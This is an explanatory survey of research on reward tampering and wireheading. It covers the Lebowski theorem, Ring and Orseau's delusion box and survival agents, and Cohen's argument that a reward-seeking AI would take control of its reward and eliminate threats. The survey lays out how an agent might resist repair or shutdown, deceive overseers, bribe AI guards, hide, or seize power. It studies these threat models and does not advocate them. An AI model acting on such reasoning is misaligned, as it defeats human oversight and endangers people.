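Defenders of the Lebowski theorem have a good objection to the table, which assigns each machine its goal without explaining how designers would convey it. People who expect a machine to refuse the shortcut often also warn that nobody knows how to give a machine a safe goal. To refuse every shortcut, the machine needs a goal that excludes edited counters, pictures held up to cameras, simulated factories and tricks that no human has thought of. The goal also has to settle whether a staple is a paperclip, and whether something too small to hold paper is one. Designers who could convey all of this could presumably also convey "make paperclips, don't endanger anyone, and ask us if you're unsure",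 so it is strange to assume that they will succeed with the paperclip goal but fail with the safe one.

If designers want paperclips but reward a machine for the number on a paperclip counter, the machine may know what they wanted, but we need some reason to think it cares about that instead of the number. On this view, a machine likely to disastrously misread the instruction "be safe" is at least as likely to edit its counter.

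A goal can be badly specified and still be about the world. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes two possible accidents, one with a machine that values its reward and one with a machine that values something in the world. The first machine, whose designers press a reward button when it pleases them, might cover the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. The second, trained to make humans smile, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its designers failed to specify what they wanted, but the machine does not value its reward. They might not notice the mistake in time, according to an answer in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), because the best a weak machine can do is make real people smile, so their method appears to work.

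Hibbard was on the other side of this earlier dispute. *Magical Categories* quotes his 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that this would lead to the smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build in reliable recognition of humans. That may be true, but the recogniser would have to remain reliable while a superintelligence searched for whatever scored highest on it.

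The smiley faces example shows that you can consistently expect designers to fail and the machine to leave its reward alone, but it doesn't show which kind of failure is more common. Omohundro said that the problem goes away if you write the utility function in terms of what you want to happen in the world, and the rejoinder is right that this is the difficult part. But it's enough for worry that a few powerful machines might end up with a bad goal about the world, so the Lebowski theorem is reassuring only if nearly all of them would end up caring about the signal and would then do no harm.

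Everitt and Hutter try to avoid writing the utility function by hand. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This alone doesn't help, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. In their example, a chess agent assigns a two-thirds probability to losing having a utility of −1 and a one-third probability to it having a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would treat this report as proof that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1 from the plan and carries it out.

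To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards match those its beliefs about utility predict. The agent must then judge losing by its present beliefs, which give ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a falsified reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent no states with falsified rewards to choose. The result covers only a single action and a single reward, and designers still need to supply suitable starting beliefs, which Everitt and Hutter describe as an open question.

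### Mistakes, submodules and permitted shortcuts

Yampolskiy doubts that even a machine with the right goal would be immune. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent has to work out what a change to itself would do, and may get it wrong. Yampolskiy reasons that if an agent judges these consequences correctly 99 percent of the time, one decision in a hundred will lead to an unsafe change, and that a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go astray as soon as it started running.

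An agent that sometimes misjudges changes to itself wouldn't necessarily lose its goals. If it had a 1 percent chance of error in each decision and the errors were independent, it would have about a 37 percent chance of making 100 decisions without one. But some errors would consist of refusing a harmless change, which leaves its goals intact. A careful agent could also refuse any change it didn't understand, or try it on a copy first, though it would still run some risk if it wanted to keep improving itself. A mistake that did change its goals could give it almost any new goal, and there is no particular reason why that goal should be keeping its reward at the maximum.

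Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general, and then switch to easier ones. That would be true of a hedonistic agent, but a realistic agent that wants paperclips could notice that it pursues goals and still only want paperclips. Yampolskiy's point may apply better to agents without any definite goal. He thinks this is why some people take drugs, and why people devoted to a cause are less likely to. *AI prediction case study 5* raises a similar objection to Omohundro, that humans are not expected utility maximisers and seldom try to become more rational. Omohundro would reply that a machine able to redesign itself has an incentive to remove its own irrationality, which people mostly can't do.

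In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong considers an agent whose parts have goals of their own. One module interprets evidence, another suggests plans, a third predicts their results, a fourth rates those results and a fifth decides. The rating module's goals might concern only the real world. But if the decision module's job is to find highly rated actions, and it becomes very good at predicting ratings, it could start choosing actions that inflate later ratings. It might even rewire the rating module, and would then have reason to protect it from repair.

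A commenter questions why the decision module would care about future ratings when its task is to make the best choice now. The objection seems right for a module that only compares the ratings of its current plans. The danger that the module will manipulate the rater is greater if designers train it on the ratings it collects over a long period, because manipulation would then raise its total rating. In Eurisko, a parasitic rule gained credit for other rules' discoveries, which shows that part of a program can come to exploit the way the rest of the program measures success.

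The writer Alexey Turchin accepts that an advanced AI might refuse to edit its reward or deceive its senses, but expects it to take the easiest route that it doesn't consider cheating. An AI built to make paperclips might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many, and stop. Designers could forbid this shortcut, but they would never know whether they had forbidden every other one. If they did ban all shortcuts, the AI would lose its ability to find new solutions.

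Turchin's example avoids the objection that the machine would have to both know and not know that it was hacking its reward. If the machine's utility is the total number of paperclips in existence, and that number is already infinite, then by its own standards it has nothing left to do. If its utility counts only the paperclips it makes, the existing ones give it no reason to stop. An easy way to satisfy a goal can also involve a lot of activity. Tiny smiley faces are an easy way to produce smiles, but a machine that maximizes their number might still use up a solar system making them.

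### How training shapes what an agent values

So far we have stipulated the agent's goal. In practice, developers train a neural network and have to infer what it values. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a network with a reward doesn't by itself make reward the network's goal.

Turner's argument is about policy gradients, a common family of training methods. The network tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. The reward is an input to the algorithm, and the network itself need never receive it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and how to grip things. The training strengthens those processes, so the robot becomes more inclined to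 tidy up.

Later, the robot learns what the button does and could press it, but Turner doubts that it would want to. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that it would then put away less rubbish. The robot refuses for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. Turner thinks this also explains why most people who know that cocaine is pleasurable don't travel across the world to get it.

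One objection is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, and a network that wants reward should get the most. Turner replies that evolution selected for animals that pass on their genes, but didn't produce animals that have this as their goal. If the robot gets reward only when the rubbish is in the bin, training selects equally for wanting reward and for wanting rubbish in bins. This reply depends on the robot getting reward only when the rubbish is in the bin. Whenever the person presses the button by mistake, or the robot can make a dirty room look clean, a robot that wants reward will get more of it than one that wants a clean room, so training will favour the robot that wants reward.

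Another objection is that the argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a web forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest example is an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this for the theoretical agent AIXI, but doubts that realistic training leads to anything like it. Some learning algorithms are mathematically proven to end up with the behaviour that gets the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume the agent keeps trying every action, including the fatal ones.

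Turner has since accepted a third objection. The original argument assumed that a network would develop other values long before it had any concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model is already thinking about how to get reward when it succeeds at a task, training can strengthen those thoughts too. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a model's main goal. Researchers can test this prediction on language models.

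Turner also expects trained agents to have several values, perhaps including a weak desire for reward, like the desire many people have for pleasure. Such an agent doesn't fit any row of the table. If it mostly wants paperclips but would also like a full counter, it can edit the counter, provided that takes only a moment, and then go back to making paperclips. It would hold back if it expected the edit to change what it wanted later. This could happen if its developers were still training it, because the false reward would strengthen its habit of editing counters.

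## What a reward-seeking agent does after the hack

Suppose the paperclip machine is reward-seeking and has just set its counter to 100. The machine maximises its return, which includes tomorrow's reward as well as today's, and tomorrow its owners may notice that there are no paperclips and reset the counter. According to the last step of the Lebowski argument, the machine now stops because nothing it does can raise its reward any further, but this is true only of today's reward.

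### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could control their own inputs. The agents are variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent that would score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh future steps.

At each step, the reward-seeking version of the agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information about the world. The utility of a step is its reward. The agent gives equal weight to a fixed number of future steps and ignores everything after them. This window moves forward with the agent, so there are always more rewards to come.

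Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent's observations all pass through the box, which runs a program that the agent can rewrite at every step. The program initially leaves the observations unchanged, but the agent could replace it with one that changes every reward to 1 and leaves the other information alone. The box represents any way a real agent might interfere with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

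The agent does not know in advance that it has a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare two plans, which we can value by average reward per step.

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1. If the box exists, the agent gets the full reward. If it doesn't, the agent gets nothing at worst.
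- Not using the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. If the box exists, the agent gets r. If it doesn't, the agent gets 1 at best.

The agent must prefer the box once the first figure is higher than the second:

P > P × r + (1 − P)

P × (2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If r is 0.9, the figure is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns a lot of reward honestly has less to gain from the box, so it may need to be surer that the box exists.

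The agent may well try the box at a lower probability than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes the worst about the box and the best about honest work. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and that trying to use a nonexistent box earns 0.3. If P is the probability that the box exists, trying is worth P + 0.3 × (1 − P), which exceeds 0.5 when P is above about 0.29.

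Ring and Orseau compare the use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. So even with a perfect reward, it can recognize anything that might take that reward away.

### Why a full reward makes survival valuable

In the first half of the paper, the agents are immortal, so they risk nothing by using the box. In the second half, Ring and Orseau make each agent's program part of the environment, so the environment can read and rewrite it. An agent can now die, meaning the environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its goal.

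Death is costly to an agent that collects a reward at every step. Suppose an agent that has hacked its reward receives 1 a day and counts the next 1,000 days. There is a 50 percent chance that its owners will wipe its program after ten days, and it would get nothing from then on. If it sits still, its expected return is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 505. If it could reduce the chance of being wiped to 10 percent, its expected return would be 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 901. Its reward stays at 1 while it works on its defences, so the work costs it nothing. (An agent whose goal can be achieved only once, and for certain, would be in a different position.)

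Ring and Orseau take this to its limit by defining a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 at every step if its original program is intact and 0 if it isn't. They then argue that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way:

1. While its original program is running, the optimal agent sets the box to report a reward of 1. If it received any less, it would not be optimal.
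2. If the environment replaces the program, the new program sets the box to report 0.
3. The agent's reward is therefore 1 when its original program is intact and 0 when it isn't, which is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

This relies on two special assumptions. The first is that the agent can falsify its reward and still see the real world, including what its true reward would have been. If the box hid everything, the agent couldn't see threats coming. The second is that only one program can replace the agent's own, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and earns zero. If the replacement also used the box and earned 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced. Repair by a machine's owners falls between these two cases. If the repaired machine would earn 80 a day by making paperclips, the repair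 reduces the hacked machine's reward by 20 a day instead of 100, so it has only a fifth as much reason to resist.

The argument also applies only to an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly, but they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs.

The value of staying alive depends on the range of rewards designers choose. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines agents that treat death as a reward of 0 from then on. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward wouldn't change an immortal agent's choices, but it reverses a mortal agent's attitude to death. An agent on the lower scale that had hacked its reward would get 0 at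 every step, the same as if it were dead, so it would have no reason to defend itself. The paper suggests that such a scale could serve as a tripwire that leads an agent to terminate itself once it becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous. That would work only if the agent couldn't find a way to give itself a positive reward.

An agent that wants to survive won't necessarily be active or aggressive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the survival agent's program for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent is confident enough that the environment works this way, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless. A survival agent might spend most of its time avoiding anything new.

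### Agents that want goals or knowledge

A reward-seeking agent can use the box and still observe the world, because its reward is only one part of what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent would lose its view of the world, because it gets its utility from observing that it has reached some goal, such as seeing a finished bridge. To use the box, it would have to replace that view with a picture of the bridge, and then it couldn't see anyone coming to switch it off. It is still quickly tempted, because each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If it could fake the necessary observations in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal honestly, it would use the box if it thought the probability that the box existed was above 1/128.

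Ring and Orseau expect this agent either to pursue its goal honestly or to find a safe state before using the box. They list hiding, eliminating threats, and negotiating as ways it might become safe. Of these, only eliminating threats would necessarily be a disaster for people.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so it learns most from observations it couldn't predict. It wrote the box's program itself, and it can't learn how the rest of the world works from the program's output. It might try the box, but it won't use it consistently. It still has to survive, since a simpleton learns nothing, but unlike the reward-seeking agent it doesn't become a pure survival agent, because it can't learn just by staying alive. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would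 keep observing the real world, but their argument doesn't show that its experiments would be safe for the people around it.

### From protecting a reward to taking control

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has learned about its box, and they don't say who might threaten it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask whether an agent would discover for itself that it could interfere with its reward. They argue that when people send a reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute that conclusion.

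Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with what Cohen calls the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or with the proximal model, in which it is the number the camera sees. Both models fit all the evidence so far because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

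Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one by one in a later post, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. Cohen imagines an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. If it thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cared about only five more rewards, it wouldn't bother with a test. If the two were about equally plausible and it had a long future ahead, it would.
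3. The agent has no large built-in bias towards the distal model. A program that has only ever played chess might have one, because "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.
4. Testing the two models is cheap. If the box shows 0.4, the agent can hold a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. A reward of 0.9 refutes the distal model. (For an agent with a short horizon, even one test might cost too much.)
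5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. The achievement in this case is lasting control over its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win. The game in this case is a contest with humanity over resources and infrastructure.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent comes to believe that what matters is the number the camera sees. It could hold up a piece of paper with a 1 on it, but people would take the paper away. Cohen therefore expects it to take control of everything that could interfere with the camera, if it can. Even then, it could use more resources. Defences against comets, for example, might raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent, and it loses no reward by making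 the effort. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so Cohen expects them to die if they lose the contest for it.

The interviewers object that it would be much easier for the agent to change its own code. Cohen replies that if the agent merely set a memory cell to the maximum, people would notice and shut it down, so it would still have to protect the cell. A hack that lasts may therefore be harder than the task, which matters for the Lebowski theorem because the theorem compares the difficulty of a task with the difficulty of hacking the reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a day for 1,000 days, for a total of 800, while an unprotected hack earns 1 a day for ten days before the owners wipe the agent, for a total of 10. The agent does better to keep working until it can defend the hack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly predicts that the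 mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent reason to preserve itself and deceive people now, and that it may pursue its ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

The designers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by pressing a button whenever the camera sees something other than the box, to mark that reward as invalid. Cohen points out that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The extra complexity might eventually make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and Cohen would like to see research on this.

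Another proposal is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, much as Gandhi judges the pill by his current values. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes such an agent. Cohen's post objects that the agent would still have a reason to control the observations from which the function calculates its reward. The paper's solution to this problem requires an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

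Designers could also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen expects an advanced agent to offer these guards maximum reward forever if they don't interfere, and sees no reason for them to refuse. This is a strong objection to using guards that want reward, but a guard that wanted the owners to remain in control would have no reason to accept the offer.

Each assumption could fail. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second, and a physically sealed environment for an agent and its operator that is meant to violate the fifth. The first is the most disputed, because Alex Turner and others doubt that trained agents try to get reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent can't master a video game within fifty attempts without deliberately working out what earns points and doing it, and that an agent that had learned this strategy would try it elsewhere. The reply shows that a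 capable agent must be able to pursue a score. It is less clear whether the agent would care about its own reward outside such games, since people can learn a game's scoring rules without wanting points for the rest of their lives. Cohen attributes this to human instincts that reinforcement learning did not create.

Cohen estimates at least a 39 percent chance of an existential catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence by 2070. To get this figure, Cohen added up deliberately generous guesses about the ways humanity might survive, including a 10 percent chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerous agent that careless developers run. These guesses are one researcher's judgements, but they make it easy to see where someone more optimistic would disagree.

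### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from the Lebowski theorem. Tampering with a reward takes less ability than taking over the world, so an AI that is becoming more capable will be able to hack its reward first. It will then do so and have no need to become more intelligent. On this view, a hackable reward is a safeguard, and making rewards harder to hack could be dangerous. A moderate amount of safety research might even be worse than very little, if it kept AI systems working until they were capable enough to threaten people.

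Cohen's last two assumptions may not apply to the first agents that hack their rewards, because those agents may be far from able to win a contest with humanity. Cohen accepts part of this objection, and thinks that people would shut down an agent that did anything alarming but couldn't take over.

But the valve works only on an agent that hacks its reward without foreseeing the consequences. An agent that expects people to repair it has a reason to wait, and greater intelligence would help it defend the hack. Altering its own predictions so that it feels certain of surviving might be easier, but that would tempt only an agent that valued its own beliefs. A reward-seeking agent would judge the change by its present predictions, and would foresee that false confidence won't stop anyone from resetting the counter.

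Developers will also remove this safeguard by making rewards harder to hack, even if safety researchers leave the problem alone. Some agents will probably still disable themselves before they become dangerous, which gives developers a harmless warning. That doesn't justify leaving rewards easy to hack, because the next agent may wait longer before hacking its reward.

### Hiding instead of fighting

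An agent could also protect its reward by going somewhere people can't reach it, so wanting a secure reward might not lead it to seek control over everyone who might threaten that reward. To use invented figures, if an agent had a 2 percent chance of being found and wiped while hiding, but a 10 percent chance of losing if it fought, it would rather hide.

An agent that hides at first may fight once it becomes more capable. If its chance of losing a fight fell to 0.1 percent, fighting would be safer than hiding, and an agent that cares only about its reward would give no weight to the harm it caused. Hiding is also difficult if the reward comes from something the agent can't take with it, such as a person pressing a button. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm a human who is part of the process that provides its reward.

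*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers whether advanced AI systems might expand into space instead of competing with people on Earth. It finds the effect on reward tampering ambiguous. More autonomy could reduce an agent's reasons for conflict in the near term, but it would make human control more indirect, so the process that provides the agent's feedback would need to be more robust. The paper also notes that some agents have a reason to interfere with human oversight that is unrelated to wanting more physical resources. Such an agent would still have this reason on its own planet if people on Earth could change its reward.

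### Criticism of power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argue that these proofs don't support the fear of a catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Like Gallow, Thorstad denies that the first claim implies the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were certain to work, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

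One of Thorstad's targets is a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

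Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest of the twelve rewards is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead realise that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so the number of rearrangements of those values that would favour something else does not affect its behaviour.

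This argument is persuasive against attempts to predict behaviour without knowing what an agent wants. But Ring, Orseau and Cohen start with an agent that wants reward and ask what would keep the reward coming. Thorstad's criticism of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is even less reassuring. In their model, an agent strips resources from any region it is indifferent to whenever it can use them to gain more elsewhere. Thorstad calls this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans without considering their welfare. Thorstad suggests that designers could avoid the problem by making the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. But a purely reward-seeking agent cares about a region only insofar as it affects the reward.

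Thorstad's bank example does bear on the premise that reward is all the agent wants. An agent that wanted a full counter but also cared about people might make a modest effort to protect the counter and go no further. Thorstad thinks designers can achieve at least this much. He reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, gave sound moral reasons for refusing to infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner. The answer shows that the model understood the objection, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had learned to value reward above everything else.

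*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of what Thorstad rejects. It proves that, in several precise senses, an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to favour options that give it more power. It also proves that no ranking of options by power can cover every pair. Such a ranking is most useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. That chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without such power are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides.

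An agent with a hacked reward could fall under either part of this rule. If it has a 98 percent chance of keeping its reward by leaving people alone, it can gain at most two percentage points by seizing power, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 98 percent likely to succeed. If its owners are about to reset the counter, it has almost everything to gain and might try even with a very low chance of success. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, they all have complete power over the order. Owners who are content to leave a machine alone with its full counter give it much less reason to fight them than owners who keep trying to repair it.

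## How bounded and unbounded utility change the answer

Whether an agent has anything left to gain depends on how its utility changes as it gets more of what it values. The paperclip machine may seem to have everything it could want once its counter reaches its maximum of 100, but some registers can hold far larger numbers, and an agent that cares about real paperclips has no counter to fill. To isolate the effect of getting more, the examples below assume that effort doesn't reduce the agent's utility.

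### Four shapes

Let x be the amount of whatever the agent cares about, such as the number on a counter or the number of paperclips in existence. The table shows four ways utility could depend on x, where e is about 2.718.

| Shape | Example | Utility at x = 100 | At x = 461 | At x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bound the agent can reach | x/100 up to x = 100, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A bound it can only approach | 1 − e^(−x/100) | 0.63 | 0.99 | just under 1 |
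| A set point it can overshoot | minus the distance between x and 100 | 0 | −361 | −999,900 |
| No bound | x/100 | 1 | 4.61 | 10,000 |

An agent with the first function gains nothing from a 101st paperclip. If it is certain that it has 100 and will keep them, no action can improve its position, but if it has any doubt, it can still work to remove that doubt.

With the second function, the agent can gain more utility even when it has no doubts. Going from 461 to 691 raises its utility from 0.99 to 0.999, and another 230 raises it to 0.9999. Each additional 230 adds a tenth as much utility as the one before, but an agent that gives up nothing to get more will keep collecting forever.

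Set points are common in biology. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could get. An agent with a set point doesn't want to accumulate anything, but it must act whenever something disturbs x. Suppose a machine wants a room to be at exactly 20 degrees, and its loss is the square of the error. If the temperature is always 2 degrees off, the machine loses 4 at each moment. Insulation that reduces the error to 0.2 degrees cuts the loss to 0.04, and better insulation could cut it to 0.0004. An agent at its set point would also resist anyone who tried to give it more of x, and one that wanted exactly 100 paperclips to exist in the world would start by destroying nearly all the existing ones.

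If utility is unbounded, the millionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so the agent keeps making paperclips for as long as it can find material.

Limiting an agent's reward doesn't always limit its utility. Suppose the agent can get at most 100 a day. If it adds up its rewards without discounting them, it can get 100,000 in a thousand days and can always gain more by lasting longer, so its utility has no bound. If each day's reward counts for 1 percent less than the previous day's, the total can't exceed 100/0.01 = 10,000.

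### Indifference at the maximum

Suppose an agent has a utility of 1, the highest its function allows, and is certain to keep it whatever happens. Sitting still, guarding the counter and painting the factory blue all have an expected utility of 1, as does every other action. The agent's rule is to choose an action with the highest expected utility, so it can choose any of them.

Even in this case, the Lebowski argument's final step, that the agent then stops, doesn't follow. Stopping is one of the tied actions, and the agent's goal doesn't favour it over the others. The agent's next action depends on how its program breaks ties. It might take the first action on a list, repeat its last action, or choose at random.

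*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes an agent that ran out of utility to gain. The paper's software runs approximate versions of AIXI and related agents in a ten-by-ten grid maze. The agent in this example gets its utility from learning, measured by how much each observation reduces its uncertainty. In one set of runs, its only uncertainty was which square contained a reward dispenser. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero. The program broke ties at random, so the agent wandered around the maze.

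Two other agents in the same maze sought observations that were hard to predict. Only the dispenser was unpredictable, because it gave out rewards at random, so these agents found it and stayed there, where they kept getting the observations they sought. After 200 steps, they had visited about 66 percent of the maze on average, while the agent that sought to learn had visited about 77 percent. Aslanides attributes the difference at least partly to that agent's random wandering once it had nothing left to learn.

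Random wandering is harmless in a maze, and it would probably be fairly harmless in a more powerful machine too, because hard tasks take many coordinated steps and an agent acting at random is unlikely to complete one. A trained neural network might instead keep acting as it did before, which could be more dangerous or more useful. Designers who want the agent to stop can add a rule that it does nothing when its options tie. But the rule applies only to exact ties, and a gain of one part in a billion is enough to break one. An agent that counts future rewards can usually find such a gain by making those rewards a little more certain, as Ring and Orseau showed in their survival argument.

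### Ten paperclips

Bostrom gives the example of a machine that is never quite certain it has achieved its goal. In the version that *Superintelligence 12* summarises, the machine's only goal is to make ten paperclips. We can give it a utility of 1 if at least ten exist and 0 if they don't. After making and inspecting them, it believes with a probability of 0.99 that it has succeeded, since one might be faulty or it might have miscounted.

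Checking can't make the goal more likely to be achieved unless the machine can act on the result. Suppose the machine's belief that it has achieved the goal is 0.99, and a check detects nine out of ten mistakes with no false alarms. The check has a 0.009 chance of finding a mistake, which would lower the belief to zero, and a 0.991 chance of finding none, which would raise it to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.99.

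The machine can raise the probability that ten good paperclips exist from 0.99 to 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999 by correcting every mistake it finds. A second check that detects nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes raises it to 0.9999.

| Checks so far | Probability of ten good paperclips | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

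All the checks after the second add at most 0.0001 in total, but stopping adds nothing. If checking has no downside, the machine does the third check, and even the tenth, which adds about nine trillionths. If the next check requires a better microscope, the machine builds one. If that requires a laboratory, or a mine to supply the laboratory, it builds those too. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion.

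A check is "free" only if it takes no effort and carries no risk. If a check has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the paperclips, perhaps by alarming people into attacking the factory, it isn't worth doing once the machine's remaining doubt is less than one in a million. But the machine could then work on making its checks safer.

A machine with this goal can also make spare paperclips, as a commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests. If it wants exactly ten, spares would spoil the result, so it can only check. Another commenter explains that it never finishes because no finite amount of evidence can raise a probability between 0 and 1 to exactly 1. Certainty would require infinite odds, and each check only multiplies the odds of success by a finite number. If that number is about ten, for example, one check raises the odds from 99 to 1 to about 999 to 1.

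An obvious remedy is to ask for ten paperclips with a probability of at least 0.95. The post considers the objection that the machine would then want to be certain that it was 95 percent certain, and so on. It answers that the machine only needs to reach 95 percent, not to know that it has, just as a program can halt when a variable passes some value without double-checking. This works for a simple program with a stopping rule, but the commenters point out two problems with a more capable machine. If it still wants the probability to be as high as possible and can rewrite itself, it has a reason to delete the stopping rule. If its utility depends on its own confidence instead, it can raise that confidence by tampering with its beliefs, like the agent that fooled its own camera.

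### What a bound does to gambles

A bound affects what the ten-paperclip machine would risk, even though it doesn't make the machine stop. The hacked machine with a 98 percent chance of keeping its reward had little to gain from seizing power, and the same is true of any agent close to its bound. If an agent is sure of a utility of 0.99 out of a possible 1, and would get 0 if it tried to seize power and failed, it will try only if its probability of success, p, is greater than 0.99.

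Now suppose the agent's utility is linear, meaning it rises in proportion to what the agent gets. The agent is again sure of 0.99, but success would bring it 1,000. The attempt is worth p × 1,000, so the agent will risk the sure 0.99 whenever p is greater than 0.00099, or about 0.1 percent.

The first agent's caution lasts only while it has a lot to lose and a real chance of failing. It also depends on how much the agent needs to reach the bound. If an agent's utility is the fraction of our galaxy's stars that it controls, its utility can't exceed 1, but each star adds the same amount. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars and people offer the agent one of them, the offer adds only one hundred-billionth to its utility, and almost any chance of getting the whole galaxy is better. For a bound to make the agent cautious, people must be able to give it most of what it wants.

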